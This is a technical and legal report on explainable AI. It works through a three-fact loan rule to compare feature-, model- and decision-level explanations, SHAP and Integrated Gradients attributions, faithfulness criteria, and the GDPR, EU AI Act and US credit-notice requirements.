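# Explaining AI systems by feature, by model and by decision: how the three levels connect and what can be guaranteed

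## What each level of explanation covers

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Developers train a modern model, rather than writing it rule by rule, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and people cannot read those numbers as reasons. When an output decides a loan or a diagnosis, people want reasons, and sometimes they have a legal right to them. In the United States, a creditor that refuses an applicant must send a notice giving the principal reasons. The official interpretation of that rule, examined in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered.

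A feature-level explanation describes what one feature does across many inputs. A model-level explanation, which the literature usually calls global, describes how the model behaves over every input it could receive. A decision-level, or local, explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives medical examples. A local method identifies what drove one prediction, while a global method might rank the tissue features that consistently influence a tumour classifier. Such rankings are called global, but strictly they are lists of feature-level facts, which do not necessarily determine how the model behaves on every input.

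The word "feature" has two meanings. In ordinary machine learning, a feature is a variable that the model receives, such as an income, a pixel or a word. This report calls these input features. In mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, a feature is usually something inside the network, but definitions vary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three and tentatively chose a property of the input that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions among the activations and nodes of a circuit as things still called features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,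 trace part of the confusion to the philosophical distinction between a vehicle and its content. For example, a direction in the activations is a vehicle, and its content might be positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. An internal feature is a vehicle that a researcher hypothesises, possibly wrongly, to stand for one concept.

### A loan rule on three facts

Take a lender that looks at three yes/no facts: A, high income; B, low debt; C, a long credit history. It approves an applicant who has A and also has at least one of B and C:

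approve = A and (B or C)

There are eight possible applicants, from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The lender approves three of them: (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1).

The rule itself is a complete model-level explanation. A feature-level explanation of income is that switching A from no to yes turns a refusal into an approval in three of the four combinations of B and C and changes nothing in the fourth. Low debt and a long history each make a difference in only one of the four combinations of the other two facts. A decision-level explanation of the approval of (1,1,0) is that high income and low debt together were enough for approval, whatever the credit history. Such a set of facts is called a sufficient reason. The refusal of (1,0,0) has a contrastive explanation instead, which is that either low debt or a long history would have reversed it.

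Another lender approves anyone with A, and anyone with both B and C. Income again makes a difference in three of the four combinations of the other two facts, and each of those facts makes a difference in one of four. The feature-level numbers are the same as the first lender's, but this lender approves five applicants out of eight.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, who also use a loan example, put the step from one decision to the whole model into a formula. Choose a set K of input features. Its local relevance for an applicant x is the probability that a random applicant z who agrees with x on K gets the same decision:

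P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on K ]

The global relevance of K is the average of its relevance to the decision on each applicant x. Let K be income alone, and let all eight applicants be equally likely. The relevance is 1 for anyone with a low income, since the lender refuses them all. It is 3/4 for an approved applicant and 1/4 for (1,0,0), the only applicant refused despite a high income. The average is 13/16, or about 81 per cent. This summarizes the lender's decisions fairly well overall, but it is far higher than the relevance of income to the refusal of (1,0,0).

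A neural network that has learnt the rule also has internal features. One unit might respond whenever B or C holds, a concept that matches no single input feature. A differently trained network might have one unit for "A and B" and another for "A and C", and approve if either responds. The two networks agree on all eight applicants, so any explanation based only on inputs and outputs fits both equally well. Finding out which computation took place requires looking inside the network.

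### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Anyone can read the loan rule and trace a particular refusal through it. Ward's guidance on assuring machine learning systems, *Interpretability techniques*, calls such models transparent and separates them from models that people explain after training, by approximating them or by picking out the inputs that mattered. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, sort readable models into families based on feature importance, rules or instances. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, reasonably reject the sharp division and place models on a continuum from black box to white box, since even a readable rule is hard to follow in practice if it uses three thousand facts instead of three. A readable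 model still has the advantage of being its own explanation, whereas somebody has to establish that an explanation made afterwards matches the model.

### Attribution and its baseline

The most common post hoc explanation is an attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to an output. Most methods take the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, called the baseline, and divide that difference among the features.

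If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the outcome for the approved applicant (1,1,0) differs by 1 from the outcome for the baseline (0,0,0). Neither high income nor low debt secures approval without the other, so a method that treats them alike gives each a half and gives credit history 0. For the same lender and applicant, changing the baseline to (1,0,0), a refused applicant with a high income, gives low debt the whole 1 and income 0, because only the debt differs.

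In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, including the choice of baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. They also warn against reading scores as causal effects. A score for income generally doesn't estimate how the prediction would change if the applicant's income rose, because her debts would probably change too.

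### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished two qualities that people tend to confuse. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one convinces people. Suppose the lender refuses (0,0,1), an applicant with a low income and heavy debts, and gives the debts as the reason. She will probably believe it and may spend years paying them off. That would make her (0,1,1), an applicant the lender also refuses.

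Faithfulness is easier to define than to test. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the model's score drops. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds up. In the (1,1,0) example, where removing a feature means setting it to 0, the explanation "income" passes the first test and fails the second. The lender no longer approves the applicant if income is removed, but also refuses the applicant if only income is kept, which gives (1,0,0). The explanation "income and low debt" passes both tests. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form and argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. The explanation "income" could mean that the approval depended on income,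 which is true, or that income was enough, which is false.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, argues instead that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and validation remains an open problem. The loan rule supports Shanklin and colleagues, because its whole process is visible and the tests still disagree. The two networks that compute the rule differently support the thesis, because no comparison of their outputs could tell them apart. Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument, though, to attributions and selected input features, judged by how the model's score responds to changed inputs.

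Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under small changes to the input, data or training run. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the same attribution method often gives different scores when run with a different random seed. This variation is noise, and less of it is better. But an explanation can be perfectly stable and still wrong, such as one that gives "income" as the reason to every applicant. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change with the input. If applicant (1,1,1) runs up debts, the approval stands, but "income and low debt" no longer describes the applicant, and the reason becomes income and a long credit history.

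### Proofs, measurements and axioms

We can prove that income and low debt suffice for (1,1,0) by fixing those two facts and checking that both values of the third give an approval. With thirty facts left free, there would be more than a billion combinations to check, and with continuous inputs the combinations can't all be listed. A verifier is a program for such cases. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and either proves the statement for every input in the region or refutes it.

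Measuring a property takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the lender's files contain nobody of type (1,0,0). The explanation "the lender approves whoever has a high income" then agrees with every decision on file, so it scores perfectly when tested on samples from the files, even though it is wrong about one of the eight possible types of applicant.

Some guarantees combine proof with sampling. Koriche and Bounia prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds a set of at most k features whose global relevance is within ε of the best possible. The user chooses both the maximum chance of failure, δ, and the margin of error, ε. The proof assumes that the input features vary independently of each other. Income, debt and credit history do not, so a lender could not rely on the guarantee as it stands.

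An axiom, by contrast, is a property that an attribution method has by construction, whatever the model. The best-known example is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. As Sarpong and Commey put it, that a method satisfies completeness is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every dataset. This is useful, but it is easy to expect too much of it. For the earlier applicant (1,1,0) and baseline (1,0,0), the scores were 0 for income, 1 for low debt and 0 for credit history, which add up to 1 as required. An applicant who wants to know whether her income mattered will read the 0 as a no, even though the lender would have refused her without that income.

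*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the user's question as a hypothesis test, in which the user decides from the scores alone between two behaviours of the model near the input, for instance whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. It proves that for every method that is both complete and linear, no such test is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because models with identical scores can behave in opposite ways near the input. A method is linear if, when a model is a plain sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline, are both complete and linear. Their scores also depend on what the model does around the baseline, which may be far from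 the input. The theorem requires that inputs be continuous or at least take many values, that the baseline reach outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models be rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

A Shapley value close to zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of clinical trials that made this mistake, concluding from values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. When the user has a specific question, they recommend changing the feature and evaluating the model many times, which can outperform far more elaborate methods.

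The axioms are also disputed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that papers in this tradition start from different axioms and usually conclude that only their own method satisfies all of them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness intuitive but overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity. Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, which is objective information drawn from the model, and an interpretation, which is the meaning people give to that evidence. Completeness constrains the evidence, but it does not settle whether a zero attribution means "this did not matter", which is a question of interpretation.

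### One attribution problem, or several

Attribution methods can score the input features, the training examples or the components of the network. In each case, the task is to find a function that assigns each item its share of the output f(x). Zhang and colleagues argue that three research communities have been working on this same problem under different names.

The same three tools are also used for inputs, training data and components. Perturbation means changing an item and observing the output. A researcher might cover a patch of an image with grey, or delete a training example and retrain the model. For components, the researcher usually runs the model once on a clean input, once with corrupted activations, and a third time with the corruption kept but a single component restored to its clean value, to see how much of the original output returns. Gradients estimate the effects of such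 changes from slopes. This takes one or a few passes through the network, while perturbation needs at least one evaluation per input feature. For training data, gradients also avoid retraining. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the results of many perturbations and uses the weights as scores. LIME does this for inputs, datamodels for training examples and COAR for components.

The resemblance is real, and it suggests experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that second-order gradients are used for inputs and training data but not yet for components. They concede that the resemblance is incomplete, since sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active internal features, fit none of the three techniques. The same technique can also answer different questions. In the network with a unit for "B or C", given the input (1,1,1), switching off low debt leaves the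 approval in place because the credit history is enough, but silencing the unit removes the approval. Perturbation therefore gives low debt a score of 0 and the unit a score of 1, and both scores are correct. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) finds the same thing within attribution to training data, where disagreements are usually about which counterfactual is under study and seldom about the quality of the estimates. For example, when a researcher deletes an example from the history of a system that gathers its own data, one counterfactual keeps the later data as it was, and another has the altered system gather it afresh.

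Zhang and colleagues list heavy computation, inconsistency between runs and the lack of reliable evaluation as open problems for all three kinds of attribution. It is also unclear how to combine the three kinds. Scores for inputs may show no reliance on a sensitive feature while scores for components reveal neurons that encode a biased pattern, and the unified view has no rule for deciding what to conclude. The unified view also stays mostly at one level, because the scores all concern a single output. Comparing them connects inputs with components but doesn't connect one decision to the whole model.

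*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) partly connects inputs to components in practice. Its algorithm, UNPACK, traces backwards through a language model after a single run. It produces one graph, which gives the strength of the links between components, the routes that led to the output and a score for each input token (a word or part of a word). The paper checks the links against ablation (disabling components and observing the effect) and the token scores against changes to the input. The scores add up because the method holds the model's internal routing weights at their values from that run. A different input would change those weights, and the graph doesn't show how.

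## Choosing the question, the level and the guarantee

A graph of one run can help a developer find out why a language model gave a wrong answer. It is of little use to an auditor, who needs to know how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. The first step in producing or judging an explanation is therefore to write down who is asking, what they will do with the explanation, which level of explanation they need, and what must be true of it for that use to be safe.

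*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences named in the literature into developers and researchers, owners, regulators, domain experts, and end-users together with the wider public. For consequential decisions, four kinds of people asking cover most cases. The table gives the affected person two rows because contesting a decision and getting a better one next time require different things.

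| Who asks | What they will do with the answer | Level that answers them | What must be true for that use to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Contest the decision | Decision-level, with the rule behind it | The reasons are the ones the model applied to this person's data |
| Affected person | Get a different result next time | Decision-level, as a contrastive reason | The suggested change, with whatever else changes along with it, reverses the output of the model that will decide next time |
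| Operator, such as a loan officer or doctor | Accept or overrule one output | Decision-level, read against feature-level knowledge | The reasons match what the model computed, and the features named bear on the real outcome |
| Auditor or regulator | Decide whether the model treats some group unlawfully | Model-level | The claim holds for every kind of applicant, including rare ones, or comes with a stated margin of error |
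| Developer | Drop an input feature or repair a fault | Feature-level, for input or internal features | Removing or altering the feature changes the model's errors as predicted |

An explanation that is safe in one row can be unsafe in another. Suppose the lender from the loan rule refuses an applicant with profile (1,0,0) despite her high income, and tells her that low debt would have reversed the decision. This gives her accurate grounds for contesting the refusal, but it fails as advice if she pays off the debt by selling the business that earns her income. Her profile would then be (0,1,0), which the lender also refuses. An auditor would learn nothing from the explanation about applicants with a low income.

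The last column also determines what kind of guarantee to look for. Rerunning the model on one changed application is enough to show whether that change reverses that decision. A claim about every kind of applicant needs a complete enumeration, a verifier, or a sample with a margin of error. The operator's requirement is harder to meet because analysing the model alone cannot establish that a feature bears on the real outcome, which takes knowledge of the world the data came from.

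### What the law requires

European and American law both give people a right to reasons for certain automated decisions. Under both, the reasons are supposed to be accurate, but neither sets a technical test of their accuracy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It entitles the people concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under the EU top court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in making or ending a contract. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation even when another firm turned the customer away.

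In the leading case on what the explanation must contain, a phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it showed her a score that indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

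In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the person profiled, could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The right covers both how the mechanism works and its result, so it extends beyond the single decision towards the model. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible. An explanation is still required when the processing is complex. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive reason. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual profile of her differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

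The ruling does less to help her check any of this. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let the recipient verify that the decision was really based on it, since otherwise a company could give a false account. The judges required a description of what the company actually applied, but they did not adopt the expert's list or say how closely an explanation must match the system. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then sees part of the system, as an outside auditor would, but its task is to decide how much the customer may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that customers must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The corresponding paragraph in the English version of the judgment mentions only which data were used. A company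 drafting an explanation would be wise to cover both.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard it. Both articles serve the operator, who needs model-level information about the system's capacities and limits, and enough decision-level information to judge each case. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it applies when a person decides on the basis of a system's output as well as when the decision is fully automatic.

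Not all of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU AI Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended Article 113, the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review reports that credit assessment is among the uses with the 2027 date. The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on the wording of the timetable Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Whether an applicant can already rely on Article 86 is therefore open to argument, though this does not affect the GDPR right.

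The Act leaves technical detail to standards, which are late, and the Official Journal text gives this delay as one reason for the amendment. Until the standards are published, a provider must make outputs interpretable but has no official way to measure whether it has succeeded.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the refusal notice with principal reasons described earlier. This is a decision-level duty that a creditor meets with a short list of features. The official interpretation does not prescribe a method for selecting them, but it gives two acceptable ones for scoring systems. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and then report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short.

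These two methods are attributions with different baselines, so they can rank factors differently. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for income and 10 for credit history. Applicants near the pass mark average 15 and 12, while all applicants average 14 and 18. The first method puts her 5 points short on income and 2 on history, so income is her main problem. The second puts her 4 short on income and 8 on history, so her main problem is history. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the choice of method could determine which ones appear in the notice. Agency guidance on applying these rules to complex models is easier to revise than the statute, so a lender should design its notices around the statute and the regulation.

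### Defining correctness before choosing a method

The law does not define a correct explanation, so whoever supplies one has to choose a definition. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice should come before the choice of method. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and then apply it to selected datasets to show what it is good for. The inventors of LIME, for example, did not define which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important and the method cannot be wrong. Haufe and colleagues think axioms do not solve this problem, because axioms are sanity checks on the scores and do not establish whether a score answers anyone's question. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions confirms this limitation for some questions.

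Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, an input feature that improves a prediction although it carries no information about the target by itself. Let y be the quantity to predict, let n be noise that is independent of y, and give the model two input features:

x1 = y + n

x2 = n

The best predictor is x1 − x2, which equals y exactly. It gives x2 a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x1, even though x2 alone provides no information about y.

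Weighing jam in its jar works the same way. The total weight, x1, is jam plus glass, and x2 is the weight of the glass. Subtracting x2 from x1 gives the weight of the jam. If the weight of the glass is unrelated to the amount of jam, x2 alone is useless for guessing that amount.

Suppose every variable is measured as a deviation from its average, and y and n each have a variance of 1. Always guessing the average then gives a mean squared error of 1. Knowing x2 alone leaves the error at 1. With x1 alone, the best linear guess is x1/2, which gives an error of 1/2. Knowing both reduces the error to 0. So x2 removes half of the original error if x1 is already known, but none otherwise.

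In one prediction, a jar holds 30 grams more jam than average and its glass is 20 grams heavier than average, so x1 is 50, x2 is 20 and the output is 30. With the average jar as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and the common form of SHAP both give x1 a score of 50 and x2 a score of −20. These scores describe the model's arithmetic correctly, since the model would have predicted 50 if the total had been the same and the glass of average weight. But a reader could easily take the −20 to mean that jars with heavier glass contain less jam, which is false.

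Even the question of whether the model's output depends on x2 has two answers. If a clerk changes only the recorded weight of the glass, from 20 to 30, the output falls from 30 to 20. If the factory moves the same jam into a jar that is 10 grams heavier, x1 and x2 both rise by 10 and the output stays at 30. Haufe and colleagues have the second experiment in mind when they conclude, from an equivalent example, that the model is invariant to changes in the suppressor. They also question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a feature. It does, provided the speaker says which experiment they mean. An explanation that correctly describes how the model responds to the clerk's edit can still be wrong about what happens when the factory uses heavier jars.

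The mistake can have serious consequences in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject a sound model, or conclude that the disease strikes older people. In hiring, a weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it corrects for the attribute's effect on another feature, such as a biased test. An auditor cannot tell which from the weight, and where the law forbids any use of the attribute, the employer may be liable in either case.

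Common quality checks do not catch the problem. One such check removes the features rated important and measures how much performance drops. Deleting x2 raises the jam model's error from 0 to 1/2, so x2 will pass this check as important. Using a readable model does not avoid the problem either. The formula x1 − x2 is very simple, yet its weights mislead anyone who reads them as facts about jam.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum criterion, the statistical association property. A method has the property if it gives a feature a significant non-zero score only when that feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target. Drawing on earlier proofs by members of the group and others, they list methods that lack it, including plain gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance, though the result for Shapley values can depend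 on how the method treats absent features. Their alternative, Pattern, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. For the jam model, it divides each feature's covariance with the output by the output's variance, which gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Later versions extend the idea to non-linear models.

The criterion is well defined and testable, unlike LIME's notion of importance, but it is too strict to be a general requirement. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both coins a score of zero. One purpose Haufe and colleagues discuss is finding diseases caused by complex interactions between unknown genes, and such a method would miss a pair of genes that worked like the coins.

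It also suits some rows of the table better than others. A developer who wants to prune useless inputs should keep x2, because the predictions get worse without it, but a score of zero would lead her to drop it. An operator or a scientist who wants to know which inputs are associated with the outcome needs x2 to score zero. Haufe and colleagues accept that a regulator, a physician and a developer have different questions and that no current method answers all of them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the association property is necessary for every purpose they consider, including model diagnostics.

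### Whether one definition can serve

The usual objection to a formal definition of explanation is that its purposes vary too much. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list at least five: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, catching faulty reasoning, improving the model and learning about the world. They consider the problem of producing a good explanation ill-defined because the answer depends on the goal, the person and the setting. In their credit example, "Why did the system deny me credit?" is about the model, while "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is about the applicant's life.

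Another of their examples shows that an explanation can be inadequate even if each statement in it is correct. A lender tells an applicant that she would have been approved if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. The lender leaves out that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model. The explanation would therefore meet a definition of correctness that applies to each statement separately, even though it omits what she would need to sue.

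This is a good argument against using a single definition, but not against having definitions. Bello and colleagues list questions such as what the smallest change is that would alter a prediction, and how far the input can change without altering it. Both are precise enough to compute. For the approved applicant (1,1,0), the smallest change is losing either the income or the low debt, while her credit history can vary freely without altering the prediction. Both answers are exactly right, and they differ because they answer different questions. Haufe and colleagues' own six-step process starts with assessing what users need, followed by a formal problem, a method, a theoretical analysis, tests on data with known answers, and finally robustness. They admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what people wanted, and recommend settling this through discussion between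 disciplines.

Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. But an explanation can fit and still be unfaithful, like the one given to the low-income applicant from earlier, who readily believed that her debts were the reason for her refusal. Martens and colleagues know this danger and put unfaithfulness first on their list of ways an explanation can fail. Fit therefore cannot define a good explanation and is better treated as a second requirement, applied to explanations that already meet the one in the last column of the table.

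### Turning purposes into checks

Official guidance mostly starts with how a system will be used, then covers the choice of model, and only then the explanation. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to consider first the conventions of their field and the harm a wrong decision could do. A system that sorts patients in an emergency department needs more scrutiny than one that sorts handwritten feedback forms. Organisations should then consider the type of data. For social or demographic data, which can carry discrimination, the ICO advises choosing the most interpretable suitable model and avoiding black boxes. More complex systems may be appropriate for biological or physical data, and safety and performance are major considerations if the stakes are high. If a lender uses unconventional data, such as a phone's location, it must record what that data is supposed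 to indicate about the borrower.

An organisation that wants to use a black box has to show that its use case and resources support one, and that supplementary tools can explain it adequately. Under the ICO's checklist, the organisation should provide a visualisation of how the model works, importance and interaction effects at the local and global levels, and counterfactual tools for individual cases. It should also tell staff and affected people that these tools do not give the full picture. The tools should provide a "reliable, accurate and close approximation" of the system's logic, but the guidance does not specify how close. The guidance lists what an organisation should consider and document for a given purpose, which makes careless choices harder to defend but does not provide a way to detect a wrong explanation.

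A quality gate is a checkpoint that an engineering project must pass before it continues. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes gates for the whole life of an AI system, including its explanations. The first explanation gate records the explanation's purpose, whether its scope is local or global, the form of the result, and whether the method works on any model or only on one kind. Later gates evaluate the explanation and how users receive it.

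Elia and colleagues' worked example scores SHAP and LIME explanations by multiplying fidelity (either 0 or 1) by robustness (from 0 to 1). To test fidelity, the developer compares the explanations with those from a model trained on shuffled labels and from a model with random parameters. If the feature rankings hardly change, the explanations reflect little of what the real model learnt, and fidelity is 0. To measure robustness, the developer retrains and tests the model on slightly different splits of the data and calculates how similar the rankings are, giving more weight to the top features. As a rule of thumb, they call anything above 0.8 good. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the explanations are perfect for the task.

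The score measures whether explanations depend on the trained model and recur across splits of the data, not whether they serve the purpose recorded at the first gate. Passing is therefore at most a precondition for relying on them. The jam model's weights of 1 and −1 would reappear on every split and collapse under shuffled labels, so its SHAP explanations should score well, yet they would still mislead a reader who wanted to know what heavy jars contain. Elia and colleagues have not yet tested the wider template on a concrete project.

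A lender could use the second row of the table to check refusal notices before sending them. If a notice recommends lower debt, the lender lowers the debt in the applicant's record, adjusts whatever else would change with it, and reruns the model. If the model still refuses, the lender does not send the notice. The rerun proves what that version of the model decides for the adjusted record, but the adjustment may be wrong because it depends on how debt, income and savings affect one another. Haufe and colleagues cite a result that reliable advice of this kind generally requires complete knowledge of those causal relations, which observational data alone cannot supply.

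## Explaining one decision with feature scores

Rerunning a model on an adjusted record tests one suggested change, but a person refused a loan often has no particular change in mind and wants to know how much each fact counted. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each input feature a score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, but they do not generally show what the model would do if a feature changed, though many people use them for that.

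### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players, with the input features as the players. The formula requires a value v(S) for every set S of features. SHAP defines v(S) as the average output when the features in S are fixed at this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the baseline data. So v(S) is the average output over the whole baseline when no features are fixed, and the output for this applicant when all of them are.

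Now reveal the applicant's features one at a time and credit each with the change in v that follows. The credits depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. For a model with d features, this gives

score of i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

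Take the lender that approves anyone with A (high income) and at least one of B (low debt) and C (a long credit history), and an applicant who has all three. Suppose that in the baseline the three facts are independent and each is true of half the applicants. The average approval rate is then 3/8. It rises to 3/4 among people with a high income, and to 1/2 among people with low debt, a long history or both, since they still need the income. Income plus either of the other facts makes approval certain. The six possible orders give these credits:

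| Order in which the facts come out | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Every row adds up to 5/8, which is this applicant's approval (counted as 1) minus the average approval rate of 3/8. The averages therefore also add up to 5/8, which is why SHAP satisfies completeness.

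Low debt has a positive score, but changing it alone would not change this decision. If the applicant ran up debts, her profile would be (1,0,1), and the lender would still approve her because of her credit history.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a SHAP score of this kind is the average of the scores you get by using each baseline applicant in turn as the only reference. Compared with (0,0,0), the applicant's scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the other facts. Compared with (1,0,0), low debt and a long history get 1/2 each. Compared with any of the other six profiles, low debt gets 0. The score for low debt is therefore (1/6 + 1/2)/8, or 1/12, and all of it comes from comparisons with people who have neither low debt nor a long history. An applicant who is thinking of borrowing more needs the comparison with (1,0,1), where low debt gets 0.

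When features are correlated, their scores also depend on how the baseline average is taken. Suppose another lender looks only at income and approves the half of applicants whose income is high. Those applicants all live in one district, and nobody else lives there. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to take the average. The observational way averages over people who share the fixed features with the applicant. Knowing the district then determines the income, so an approved applicant's income and district get 1/4 each. The interventional way lets the other features vary regardless of the fixed ones. It gives income 1/2 and the district 0, but it has to run the model on low earners from the rich district, and there are none. Most users get interventional scores, because they are easier to estimate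 and the most widely used Python package computes them. They suit finding out which inputs the model's formula uses. An investigator who suspects that income is a proxy for the district might prefer observational scores.

### How Integrated Gradients divides an output

Integrated Gradients needs a model with slopes, such as a neural network. It follows a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and measures, at each point, how steeply the output responds to each feature:

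score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

A feature's score is its change from b to x multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. Over each tiny step, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its change. Adding up these output changes over the whole path gives f(x) − f(b), so this method is complete too.

The loan rule has no slopes, because it jumps from refusal to approval. A network that has learnt it will compute some smoother function that agrees with the rule when every fact is 0 or 1. One such function is

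f = A × (B + C − BC)

On the way from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), all three facts equal t. The slope for A is 2t − t², which averages 2/3, and the slope for B is t(1 − t), which averages 1/6. SHAP gives the same scores when (0,0,0) is the only reference. If A² replaces A in the formula, the function still agrees with the rule on all eight applicants, but the scores become 5/6 for income and 1/12 for each of the others. Two networks that make identical decisions can thus get different scores because they behave differently at values no applicant has, such as 0.5 for low debt.

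The slope for B is 0 in both versions at the end of the line, where the applicant is. This is expected, since changing B alone does nothing. The positive score comes from earlier points on the line, where C is not yet fully true.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With ten evenly spaced midpoints, the scores for the first function add up to 1.0025 instead of 1. A developer can use this difference to judge whether the steps are small enough, but not to choose the baseline.

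### What completeness and linearity leave open

Take a model that adds up separate functions of its features, and suppose income enters only through a function g. Linearity keeps the other features' functions out of the income score. Completeness then leaves only one possible score, apart from a constant that is the same for every such model:

score of income = g(this applicant's income) − average of g over the baseline

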